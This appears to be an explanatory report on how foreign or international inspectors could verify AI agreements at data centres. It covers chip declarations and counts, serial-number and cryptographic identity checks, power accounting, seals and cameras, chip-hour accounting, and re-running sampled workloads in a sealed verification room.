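# Physical inspection of data centres for AI chips: what inspectors would check and why it is hard to scale

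## What are data-centre inspections meant to verify?

In this report, a data-centre inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a building that houses computers, to check whether its operator complies with an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Inspectors have visited missile bases and chemical plants under arms-control treaties for decades. Under an agreement to limit AI development, they could also visit the data centres where companies and governments train and run AI models. No such agreement existed in early December 2026, so these inspections are mostly still proposals, though there is some relevant experience from arms control and export control.

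Inspectors at a data centre would want to know whether it holds AI chips, the specialised processors behind modern AI, and what those chips are computing. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart therefore conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an agreement would do better to track chips than buildings. They wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects the present course of AI development to end in human extinction. They published it in November 2024 and posted it as a preprint in June 2025.

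### AI chips and the work they do

A data centre is a building, or part of one, used mainly to house computer systems. It contains racks of servers and the equipment that supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Operators usually give its size as the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). Many data centres have little to do with AI. They store files, serve web pages, process payments or run the internal networks of government departments.

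An ordinary server does its computing on a central processing unit (CPU), which has from a few cores to a few hundred. Each core can follow its own long, branching list of instructions. Designers of AI chips give up much of that flexibility to fit in thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, with very fast memory to supply them. This suits neural networks, because running one consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and the chip can calculate the entries of the result at the same time. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Newer chips do more work than older ones, so analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100.

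A treaty would need a more precise definition than that. Scher and Thiergart use the one in US export controls, which depends on a chip's total performance, its performance density (roughly, performance for its size) and whether the maker markets it for data centres. Most CPUs and most GPUs for personal computers fall outside this definition. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, a plain-language version from March 2026, adds that states will eventually have to revise the definition, because better algorithms get more out of weaker hardware.

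AI chips do two broad kinds of work. The first, training, sets or changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The chips run examples through the model, measure the error and adjust the parameters slightly, over and over. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says the most powerful models of that year took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. An H100 can perform around 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and developers get perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, the training run would take a single chip almost 800 years and 10,000 chips about a month.

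Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies. One reply takes very little computing, and a small model can run on a laptop, but a popular service can keep a very large number of chips busy all day.

MIRI points out that most chips that run AI models can also train them, so inspectors would need to know the chips' workload, meaning the job they are running, as well as their number. A hall with 10,000 H100s might be used for a permitted chatbot service or a forbidden training run, and the number of chips only limits how large the run could be.

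Developers can spread one training run over several sites, which is called distributed training. They prefer to keep the chips close together because the chips constantly exchange updates, but separate sites can exchange updates over a network. Inspectors could therefore find a modest number of chips at each of several sites that are all part of one large run.

What inspectors should look for depends on which chips, site or cluster sizes, and activities the agreement covers. Scher and Thiergart focus on large runs of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. They consider the size of such a run an imperfect proxy for danger, and expect that substantial risk may later come from further training of existing models, or from inference alone. An agreement that covered those activities would give inspectors much more to check.

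### Why agreements would centre on chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, and in principle an agreement could restrict any of these. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, makes the case for starting with computing power. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, requires computing power, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas a chip is a physical object that a government can count and whose sale it can block. Production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the brief.

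The board also counts detectability among the advantages, since large-scale development takes large clusters of machines. Scher and Thiergart, however, think a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000, because AI chips look much like other computer equipment and a cluster of that size draws only about 6 MW. The disagreement is mostly about size. Outsiders have a fair chance of finding a forbidden project and asking to inspect it if it needs one enormous site, but they may never find it if it can be spread across a dozen ordinary-looking buildings.

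### Checking a rival's word

In arms control, verification means the procedures one party uses to gain confidence that another is keeping the rules, usually by detecting violations. Enforcement is separate and concerns what the parties do after they find a violation. Friendly governments can often manage without much verification, but rivals cannot. The Lowy Institute's September 2026 commentary *AI needs trust* argues that a signatory that cannot check on the others has an incentive to assume the worst of them and cheat in turn. Each may prefer that everyone slow down, but still race for fear of being the only one to do so.

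Wasil and colleagues want a verification method to be very likely to catch a violation, and to give warning before the violator gains a meaningful lead. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent with the resources of a major state, willing to spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and possibly billions more on defeating the inspectors. Against such an opponent, they want verification to make cheating far harder, for instance by slowing a forbidden training run more than a hundredfold. They add that weaker measures could still help, especially in combination.

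A model's code and parameters may be among the inspected state's most valuable secrets. The Lowy Institute's commentary raises the danger that an inspector from a country with its own AI companies could use the visit to study a competitor's methods. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as where the computers are and how powerful they are, could reveal other strategic information. Much of the technical work on inspection therefore aims to answer the inspectors' questions while showing them as little else as possible.

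In most proposals, a state first declares its relevant facilities to the other parties or to an inspecting body, and inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find. At each declared facility, or declared site, they would carry out a chip count, to check that the AI chips match the declared ones in number and identity, and a workload check, to check that the computing is permitted and matches what the state declared. Wasil and colleagues would also have inspectors look for signs of hardware tampering and confirm that the site meets agreed security rules. Since a site can change after inspectors leave, an agreement might add continuous monitoring by cameras, seals, sensors or resident inspectors, either between visits or in place of them.

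Routine visits would never reach an undeclared site, meaning one that the state has left out of its declaration. Other parties would first have to suspect that the site exists, based on satellite images, electricity data, customs records or an insider. They could then request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Wasil and colleagues model these inspections on the rules for chemical weapons. Once a state has submitted what should be a full list of its AI chips, an unlisted cluster is itself a breach, and nobody has to prove what it was computing.

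Accounting for chips and checking their workloads depend on each other. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can be confident no dangerous project is secretly under way if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. If a tenth of the chips were missing, even a perfect workload check at every declared site would leave a large gap.

### What states have agreed so far

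No AI arrangement that governments had announced by early December 2026 is known to include a right to inspect data centres. The United States and China came closest to a bilateral arrangement in September, when they set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The official texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces in part, refer to exchanging views on risks and benefits. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue covers model testing and serious incidents and includes no commitment to slow development.

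*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission urged UN members to consider a new international body that would, among other tasks, verify compliance with common standards. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the call. The US government had already decided to press the other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026).

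In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the China-backed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The aims listed in China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) concern cooperation, governance and shared benefits, and do not mention inspection. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the accord that President Trump and AI executives signed in September includes independent audits. It is voluntary, however, and binds no other state. Britain hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure global guardrails, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December, stresses that it would need the support of both the United States and China.

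### The argument for chips over buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue in an appendix that an agreement should track AI chips. They first consider the alternative of requiring each state to declare all its medium and large data centres. Their example threshold is 5 MW, which would power roughly 4,000 H100s by their figures.

Such a rule would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, too many to inspect easily. Some would also be very sensitive. A data centre that runs a government's classified networks could be well above 5 MW, and the government would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors in, even if it contained no AI chips. A rule about buildings would therefore cause disputes over some sites that have no bearing on AI.

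If the government gives way and lets the inspectors in, they would check whether the building contains AI chips and, if so, what the chips are doing. An AI agreement gives them no reason to examine the payroll system or the email servers. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest: "Perhaps it would have been easier to simply monitor the chips".

They support this with a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity went to uses other than AI, and infer that most sites covered by a building rule would have no AI chips. The estimate dates from 2024, and AI's share has probably grown since. It also measures electricity, which only roughly indicates the number of buildings. The rest of the argument does not depend on the estimate. Even if half of all large data centres held AI chips, inspectors would still be asking about the chips, and the classified sites would still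 be a problem.

A harder question is how to establish that a classified building contains no AI chips. Under a rule about buildings, inspectors search it. Under a rule about chips, the other parties rely on records of where chips are, and can rule the building out if every chip that left the factories is known to be somewhere else. That spares the government a visit, but only if the records are nearly complete, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that millions of AI chips were already in use by 2024 without any central record of their location. If a classified building does hold AI chips, they would need checking like any others under either rule.

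Despite its title, the appendix "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers" recommends monitoring both. It argues that chips are likely to be the more reliable target when the opponent is a determined state, but that focusing on data centres may be enough in a less hostile setting, such as domestic regulation.

They do not reject physical inspection either. It could start sooner than their other method of locating AI chips, which is to have the chips report their own location through tamper-resistant hardware. They judged that hardware to be at least two years away. They wrote that inspection was already technically feasible, and MIRI's 2026 summary says it could begin "almost immediately". The main obstacle is political, since states would have to grant access.

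Under the proposed inspection scheme, each state would report the data centres that house AI chips, identify and count the chips in them, and keep a registry up to date. Inspectors would then visit the reported sites and check that a random sample of the expected chips was there. Cameras and perimeter controls would detect any chips moved between visits.

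## How would inspectors find and count the AI chips in a building?

A chip count starts with the operator's declared list of AI chips, which inspectors need before they travel. Without it, they could walk through a data centre and estimate how many chips it holds, but they could not tell whether any were missing.

### The declaration

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, sets out what states would have to declare about their chips. Under Article V, each state would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. The register would list their location, type and quantity, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where these exist, and the interconnects that link them into clusters.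 The state would update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers and cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover clusters far smaller than a large data centre.

Inspectors can use the type and quantity of chips to work out how much computing the site can do and roughly how much electricity it should use. Serial numbers distinguish one chip from another, so an operator cannot show inspectors the same chips at two sites. The interconnects show how well the chips could work together on one training run.

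Nuclear inspectors work in much the same way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how states declare how much nuclear material they have and where, and how inspectors check those declarations by taking measurements, verifying the layout of facilities and keeping them under surveillance. Chips are in one respect easier to account for than uranium, because each chip is a separate unit with its own number, while plants process uranium in bulk.

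Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give a step-by-step procedure for a visit. They wrote the paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and designed the procedure for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls. BIS wants to know whether exported chips are still where the buyer is supposed to keep them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same methods could later help monitor international agreements.

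Before the visit, the company sends the inspectors its export licence, a statement of what the chips are for, an inventory with serial numbers, a floor plan or rack map, and the shipping and receiving logs that show the chips arrived. It also sends the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors.

BIS would often have little to compare these papers with. Its licence applications and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over time, which may differ from the number at a given site today. Its general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. Only data centres in a special approval scheme must keep such logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald think a visit can still be useful without exact records. If a building is too small to hold the very large number of chips a company should have there, the inspectors have probably found a violation.

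### Checking the building against its plans

On arrival, inspectors would check the credentials of the people who meet them. Before counting chips, they would need to know that they had seen every room in the building, because a count covers only the rooms they enter.

Inspectors could look for hidden halls by measuring the known ones, comparing the interior with the outside walls, and following power cables and cooling pipes to where they end. A hidden hall would be difficult to disconnect from the rest of the building because its chips would need power, and nearly all the electricity they used would turn into heat that had to leave the site. If a thick cable or coolant pipe led into a space missing from the plan, inspectors would have good reason to ask to see inside.

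Builders could design data centres so that AI chips are easier to find and count. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, publishes guidelines for designing facilities that are easy to inspect. A data centre built on the same principle might have a single loading bay and a separate hall for AI chips. Under the MIRI draft, states should avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers. The draft compares this to a rule in START I, the 1991 US–Soviet nuclear treaty, against basing long-range missiles at space-launch sites. But according to the draft's commentary, operators often mix the two kinds of hardware today, and separating them might cause more trouble than monitoring mixed sites.

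At a suspected undeclared site, inspectors would have no plan or inventory, but they would have a simpler question to answer, which is whether the building is a large data centre. Scher and colleagues expect that anyone who gets inside one will immediately recognise it from the server racks and cooling equipment. They give the example of aluminium smelters, which use about as much electricity as large data centres. Inspectors might visit every smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre, and each visit could be short.

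### Recognising an AI chip

Inspectors would have a harder job in a building that is openly a data centre, where they have to tell AI chips from other computer equipment. From the aisle they would see the servers but not the chips inside them. A standard H100 server holds eight GPUs under large heat sinks and draws around 10 kilowatts (kW), many times as much as an ordinary server. Thick bundles of fast network cables usually connect it to nearby servers.

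Inside the server, the most useful sign of an AI chip is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips mounted right beside the processor so that data can reach it very quickly. Scher and colleagues say a large amount of HBM, together with circuits specialised for multiplying tables of numbers, would identify current AI chips. Both features are under the heat sink, so inspectors would normally read the model number and look up the maker's specifications. They might remove a few chips for a closer look.

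Cooling is a weaker sign of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call it the key feature that separates data centres from other buildings, which helps analysts find data centres in satellite images. It is less useful for telling one kind of data centre from another. Some of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, but some H100s are air-cooled, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could hide the remaining differences fairly easily.

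In a mixed hall, a few AI servers may stand among hundreds that store files or run databases. An inspector who checks only the racks marked "AI" on the operator's map will miss any AI servers in other racks. Inspectors would have to sample from all the racks, including those not marked "AI".

Chips sold for other purposes also make counting difficult. Scher and Thiergart's definition of AI chips excludes most gaming GPUs, but they warn that developers might one day pool large numbers of these for training, as cryptocurrency miners have pooled computers. Inspectors using this definition could then count no AI chips in a building that uses gaming GPUs for AI work.

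Older or unfamiliar designs may lack the usual signs. The American companies Groq and Cerebras have sold AI processors that keep their working data in memory on the processor and use no HBM. Cerebras's processor is also about the size of a dinner plate and looks nothing like a GPU. An inspector with a checklist based on Nvidia's products could miss either one. Chinese companies also design AI chips, and foreign inspectors may have little independent information about them.

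Scher and colleagues avoid some of these problems because their rule does not depend on a sharp definition of an AI chip. It covers any set of chips that someone could configure to train or run AI and whose combined capacity exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, whatever the operator calls them. Inspectors would still have to work out how many H100-equivalents an unfamiliar chip is worth. They could time a test program on it, but the operator might slow the chip down during the test.

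### Serial numbers and identity keys

Once the inspectors know which machines matter, they count the chips. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, they compare the total with the number reported to BIS, read the serial numbers on a random sample, and review the operator's rack-by-rack inventory or equipment database. The smaller the discrepancy they want to catch, the more chips they need to sample. The inspectors should choose the sample themselves, late enough that the operator cannot prepare those machines.

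If inspectors pick serial numbers from the declaration and ask to see those chips, they can discover that some are missing, but they cannot find undeclared chips, which are not on the list. To find those, they have to pick racks on the floor and check their contents against the declaration. Export officials care mainly about missing chips, which may have gone to a forbidden buyer. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would need to sample from both the declaration and the racks, since an extra thousand chips in a declared hall could be as serious as a thousand missing ones.

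Someone can copy a printed serial number onto another chip or a dummy. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the serial number stickers for signs of tampering and to test that the equipment works, partly because US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that smugglers had shown inspectors non-working replicas of servers.

An electronic identity is harder to fake. Many recent AI chips contain a private key, a secret number that never needs to leave the chip. The maker keeps a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature but not to produce one. An inspector sends the chip a new random number each time, the chip signs it with the private key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. Because the number changes, a recording of an earlier reply would not pass the check.

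This test needs a working, powered-on chip, so it cannot identify broken chips or spares on a shelf. If someone extracts the private key, another device can impersonate the chip. Scher and Thiergart point out that H100s have such a key, but they doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a capable state with physical access. Inspectors would also need to make sure that the reply came from the chip in front of them and not over the network from a chip in another building, for example by disconnecting the server during the test.

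Avellar and Grunewald suggest using the printed numbers as a first screen and the electronic test as confirmation, because the electronic test takes more time and resources. Inspectors would then photograph the equipment they checked, with the time and location recorded in each image, and save screenshots of the matching inventory entries. Their final report would list the serial numbers they verified, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations and what should happen next.

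Some discrepancies will be innocent, because chips fail and technicians replace them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which found that staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a site with 5,000 chips would replace 22 or 23 a year, or five or six between quarterly updates of MIRI's proposed register. Inspectors who found four unfamiliar serial numbers should therefore ask for the repair log before suspecting cheating, though repairs would not plausibly explain four hundred.

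### Power accounting

Inspectors can also check the count by calculating how much power the declared chips should draw and comparing that with the site's metered power use. Scher and Thiergart call this power accounting.

Suppose an operator declares 5,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart put the power use of a data centre with that many chips at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip. The chip itself uses up to 0.7 kW, and the rest goes to the other parts of the server and the equipment around it. If the meter shows 7.2 MW when the declared chips are working at full power, 1.2 MW is unexplained, which is enough to run another 1,000 H100s.

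The excess might have an innocent cause, such as an inefficient cooling system or a hall of ordinary servers. Inspectors would have to estimate and subtract the power these use before drawing any conclusion, and their estimate would have a margin of error. A 10 per cent error at this site would be 0.6 MW, enough to power 500 H100s, which is more than thirty times the threshold in MIRI's draft.

Even the figure for power per chip varies between sources. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 kW each. At that rate, the 5,000 chips would draw 5 MW, not 6. The difference would power 800 to 1,000 more chips, so inspectors would need power measurements from the site's own servers before relying on the calculation.

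Counting chips from power use is even harder when a building mixes old and new ones. For example, a hall might have 5,000 older chips that need 0.6 kW each and 2,500 newer ones that need 1.2 kW each, including their share of the servers' power, for a total of 6 MW. If the operator removes 1,000 of the older chips and secretly installs 500 more of the newer ones, the total is still 6 MW, but the site can do more computing because newer chips do more work per watt. Scher and Thiergart cite an efficiency improvement of about 1.6 times a year, so chips two years newer do roughly two and a half times as much work with the same electricity. Ordinary servers in the same hall cause a similar problem because the meter cannot show which machines used the power.

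A busy chip also draws far more power than an idle one, so an operator could hold the 5,000 declared H100s to four-fifths of their normal power and use the 1.2 MW saved to run 1,000 undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting how much power a given job should draw as an unsolved research problem. Such predictions are meant mainly for checking what chips are computing, but inspectors would also need them to count chips from power use.

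Separate meters on each row of racks would narrow the uncertainty. Undeclared chips would then need their own power supply, and inspectors could look for its cable or generator. Even so, power accounting would miss chips in storage, which draw no power. It is a good way to detect a large secret hall but not a few hundred extra chips, so it can only supplement a physical count.

### Staff and cost

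Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective and well established, but also invasive, labour-intensive and costly. They recommend it for high-risk exports rather than for routine use. They say they judged costs qualitatively, and they give no figure for the number of inspectors or the price of a visit.

The 5,000 H100s in the example would fill 625 servers. If two inspectors need half an hour to open a server, check its eight chips and close it again, they would take about 39 working days to check the whole site, or just over three to check a sample of 50 servers. The half-hour is an assumption, and the real time would depend on the server's design and on how cooperative the staff were.

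Uppsala University (2026) puts the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. At those rates, salaries for the full count would come to roughly $30,000 to $45,000, which is modest for a site whose chips cost more than $150 million at 2025 prices. Travel, equipment and interpreters would add to the bill, as would disruption, because opening one server can interrupt a training run that uses thousands of chips.

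Recruiting inspectors may be a bigger problem than paying their wages. Uppsala University notes that senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, so an inspectorate would compete with employers that can pay many times as much. This competition probably matters less for counting chips than for judging what they compute, because an experienced data-centre technician could read serial numbers and trace cables without knowing how to train a frontier model.

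BIS is already short of people and money. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect that to close the gap. They would let private auditors carry out many of the checks, though BIS would first have to create a system for accrediting them. Under a treaty between rivals, each side might refuse to rely on auditors the other had approved.

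Video is a cheaper option. In one version, a member of the operator's staff carries a camera through the building while a remote auditor chooses where to go and which servers to open. The auditor can check that the video is live by making unpredictable requests, such as asking the staff member to hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as only moderately effective, because software can now generate convincing video in real time. It would suit a follow-up to an earlier visit better than a first count.

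### Keeping the count valid after the visit

A count describes the site on one day only, and visits alone cannot provide continuous monitoring, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes.

The simplest safeguard between visits is to restrict transfers. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require a state to give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, wait for approval from the treaty's technical body, and let inspectors watch the move. In an emergency, the state could move the chips first and give notice as soon as practicable. Operators would presumably keep declared spares on site, since a failed chip may need replacing within hours.

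Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body had certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts from them without permission. Otherwise, an operator could explain any missing chip by saying it had failed and been scrapped. Someone might also repair a discarded chip and use it elsewhere.

Inspectors could catch unreported moves of chips by controlling the building's entrances and exits. Scher and Thiergart propose jointly monitored entrances through which all equipment must pass, and think that ordinary fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could watch them. The 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors to stay at the gates of certain missile factories, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. This method is harder to apply to AI chips because a chip fits in a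 backpack, so guards would have to search people and their bags as well as vehicles.

Cameras inside the halls would provide a second check. Scher and Thiergart suggest pointing them at the chips to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies one, and expect that inspectors would want to install their own cameras. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of at least one other, which would record anyone tampering with it. Each camera would hold an identity key, like the one in a chip, to prove that the pictures came from that device. They also mention a system from nuclear verification that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items. To fool it, an intruder would have to fake the laser measurements as well as the video.

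Some of the equipment is hard to get. Avellar and Grunewald report that the IAEA's tamper-resistant cameras are not on general sale. They found a commercial model that seemed suitable, but could not confirm that it records the time and place in its images.

Inspectors could also fit racks or servers with seals that break visibly when someone opens them. If a seal was still intact on the next visit, inspectors would not need to recount the chips behind it. A broken seal would show that someone had been inside, but not what they had done, so inspectors would have to check that rack or server again. Seals would also complicate repairs. Technicians in a busy data centre regularly need to open servers, and each time an inspector would have to attend, or someone would have to record the work on camera and fit a new seal.

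*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the online forum LessWrong, argues that neither seals nor cameras can give full assurance against a highly capable state, because the state could secretly practise defeating them on copies. The draft therefore assumes continuous physical monitoring of the hardware, possibly by vetted guards from diverse backgrounds. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that inspectors would at first have ongoing access to the chips, alongside cameras and power measurements. The inspected state would also worry about inspectors spending months beside its most valuable computers, and the LessWrong draft suggests that it could insist on mixed teams whose members would watch one another.

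## How would inspectors find out what the chips are computing?

Inspectors who have counted every chip in a hall still do not know whether the chips are training a model, serving users or simulating the weather. The servers look the same in each case because only the software and data in their memory differ. The owner could show what the chips are computing by giving inspectors access to the code, the data and the model, but wants to keep all three secret.

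Inspectors have to check the declared work and, as Baker and colleagues point out, also rule out undeclared work, since an operator could truthfully report what its chips do during the day and train a forbidden model at night.

### Accounting for chip-hours

Inspectors can look for undeclared work by accounting for the chips' time in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, so a site with 5,000 H100s has 3.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares how many went to each use, such as a chatbot service or research, and how many were idle or under repair. Inspectors confirm as much of this as they can and treat the rest as time in which the chips could have done anything.

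Suppose inspectors can confirm what the chips were computing for 90 per cent of a month's chip-hours, leaving 360,000 unconfirmed. At a realistic 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour, the site could perform 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP in those hours. It would need 19 months at that rate to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP used to train a leading 2024 model. If inspectors could confirm only half the chip-hours, it would need less than four months.

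Whether accounting for 90 per cent of a site's chip time is enough depends on the agreement's limit. At one site of this size, the unexplained tenth would exceed a limit of 10²³ FLOP in six days. With the unexplained time at twenty such sites, a state could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month if it managed to spread one training run over all of them. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained chip-hours for the whole country.

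Inspectors need to know how much of each chip's capacity the declared work used, as well as how long it ran, because a busy chip may have capacity to spare. When a chatbot writes a reply, for example, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and a second program can use the idle arithmetic units.

### Re-running a sample of the work

The most direct way to check a declared job is to re-run it and compare the results. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the origin of much of this work, proposed that AI chips log traces of their activity, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's account of a training run. Baker and colleagues describe a version that could work with existing chips. Inspectors would re-run part of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides can physically secure, and use sensors such as power meters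 to check that the declared jobs account for all the computing at the site.

The operator would record each job's model, input, settings and output, and promptly give the inspectors a hash of the record, which is a short string calculated from it. The hash would not reveal the record's contents, but any change to the record would produce a different hash, so the operator could not rewrite it later without detection. Inspectors would choose records at random, the operator would produce them, and the trusted computers would check the hashes and repeat the calculations.

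A fairly small sample can be enough, and the number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *n* random checks all miss the false ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is 5 per cent, *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So 300 clean checks give 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent of the records are false, and 3,000 lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, according to the sampling table in the forum version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*.

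That arithmetic assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. It also concerns the share of records rather than the share of computing. One forbidden training run could be a single record among millions of short chatbot replies, so a random sample of records would almost never include it. Inspectors should instead sample chip-hours at random and ask what job each belonged to. However many they sample, they learn nothing about unrecorded work, so they also need to know the total amount of computing.

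Re-running a computation works best if the second result matches the first exactly, but it does not always match. A chip rounds as it adds, so the order of the additions can change the answer. For example, if a chip rounds to three digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it gets 1,000, because it rounds each 4 away. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. A large model performs so many additions that these small differences can eventually change a word in its reply.

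Recent experiments suggest that inspectors could check inference by rerunning it and comparing the outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that outputs on Nvidia hardware can be reproduced to the last bit without slowing the original service. The operator has to record the type of chip, the exact parameters of the model and the number of requests the chip was handling at once. The software must also avoid operations in which the order of additions depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

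Inspectors might not need the operator's software to check what the chips computed. Much AI work on Nvidia chips uses cuBLAS, a library of mathematical routines whose inner workings Nvidia does not publish. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes a rewritten version of cuBLAS's matrix-multiplication routines whose results matched the original's in every bit on the H100, GB200 and GB300. Matrix multiplication is the largest part of running a model, but not the only one.

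Training is harder to re-run. Each step starts from the parameters that the last step produced, so inspectors need a saved copy of the model from just before the stretch they want to check, and the training data for that stretch. They also need enough computing power to repeat work that may have occupied thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues list as a further open problem how to detect code or data that an operator has designed to pass a partial re-run.

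Confirming that chips ran inference also gives inspectors evidence about training. If they can show that permitted chatbot work used nearly all of a site's computing capacity, little was left for a forbidden training run. Inspectors have a much harder job when a site declares a large permitted training run.

### Checking the work without seeing it

Re-running a job requires the model and the customer's input, and a state will not hand either to a rival. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya that MIRI published in 2026, proposes a way around this. The method is meant for hostile states that do not trust each other's chips, and it relies on guarding the equipment continuously.

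The first component is a network tap, a simple device on the cable that connects a group of AI servers to the outside. It copies everything that passes, including users' questions and the model's replies, and calculates hashes of the data. The tap sends only the hashes out of the building. The operator keeps the data, along with a list of which hashes belong to which jobs, and calculates the same hashes itself to check that the tap is sending nothing else.

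Perhaps months later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random. The operator takes the matching data and the model into a sealed room inside its own data centre. Each side has its own computers there, and both sets check the data against the hashes, re-run the job and test whether it was permitted. If the two sets agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If the job passed the checks, the verdict could be just the list of hashes checked.

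The draft relies on simple optical parts to keep secrets inside the sealed room. The simplest optical splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which sends the same light down two paths. Both sides can check under a microscope that it contains no electronics. Splitters let the operator see everything the inspectors' computers send. Other optical parts let light through in one direction only, so a cable that brings requests into the room cannot carry secrets out. The operator also receives and retransmits each outgoing message, which removes any information hidden in the timing or colour of the light.

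Dishonest inspectors could still rig their computer to fail depending on the data, and learn one bit about it from whether the computer failed. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before investigating.

An operator fails the check if it cannot produce the data needed for a re-run, or if the data does not match the hash. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the job, or there may have been a technical fault. If the two sides' computers give different verdicts, neither verdict is released from the room, and the discrepancy prompts an investigation.

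As an optional extra, inspectors could test what is in a server's memory by filling it with unpredictable data and asking for random pieces back. A server that had secretly stored the data elsewhere, to keep its memory free for other work, would have to fetch each piece over a network, and the inspectors could measure the delay. According to the forum version, a network fetch takes one or two microseconds, compared with 0.2 or less from the server's own memory.

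Parts of this system already exist. Stock exchanges and telephone companies record network traffic on a large scale, and Deutsche Börse used 60 commercial devices to do so in Frankfurt. The system as a whole is only a design, which Cankaya published as a draft partly so that specialists would point out its mistakes. It is meant to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to be installed within weeks or months.

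Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed room. They let an operator prove mathematically that it ran a particular model without revealing the model. Each proof takes a lot of computation. The forum version cites a measurement of about 800 seconds of GPU time per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to keep false records below 0.03 per cent at a site with 200,000 GPUs. The proofs would confirm the inference that the operator declared, but they would not reveal work it had left out.

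### The dispute over false alarms

Readers of the draft on the forum LessWrong raised two main objections. One commenter argued that exact re-running demands far more than the draft implies, because every part of the system must behave the same way each time, including the mathematical routines, the communication between chips and the handling of data. Any software update can break this consistency. Honest operators would face this burden too, and might move serious work to computers outside the scheme.

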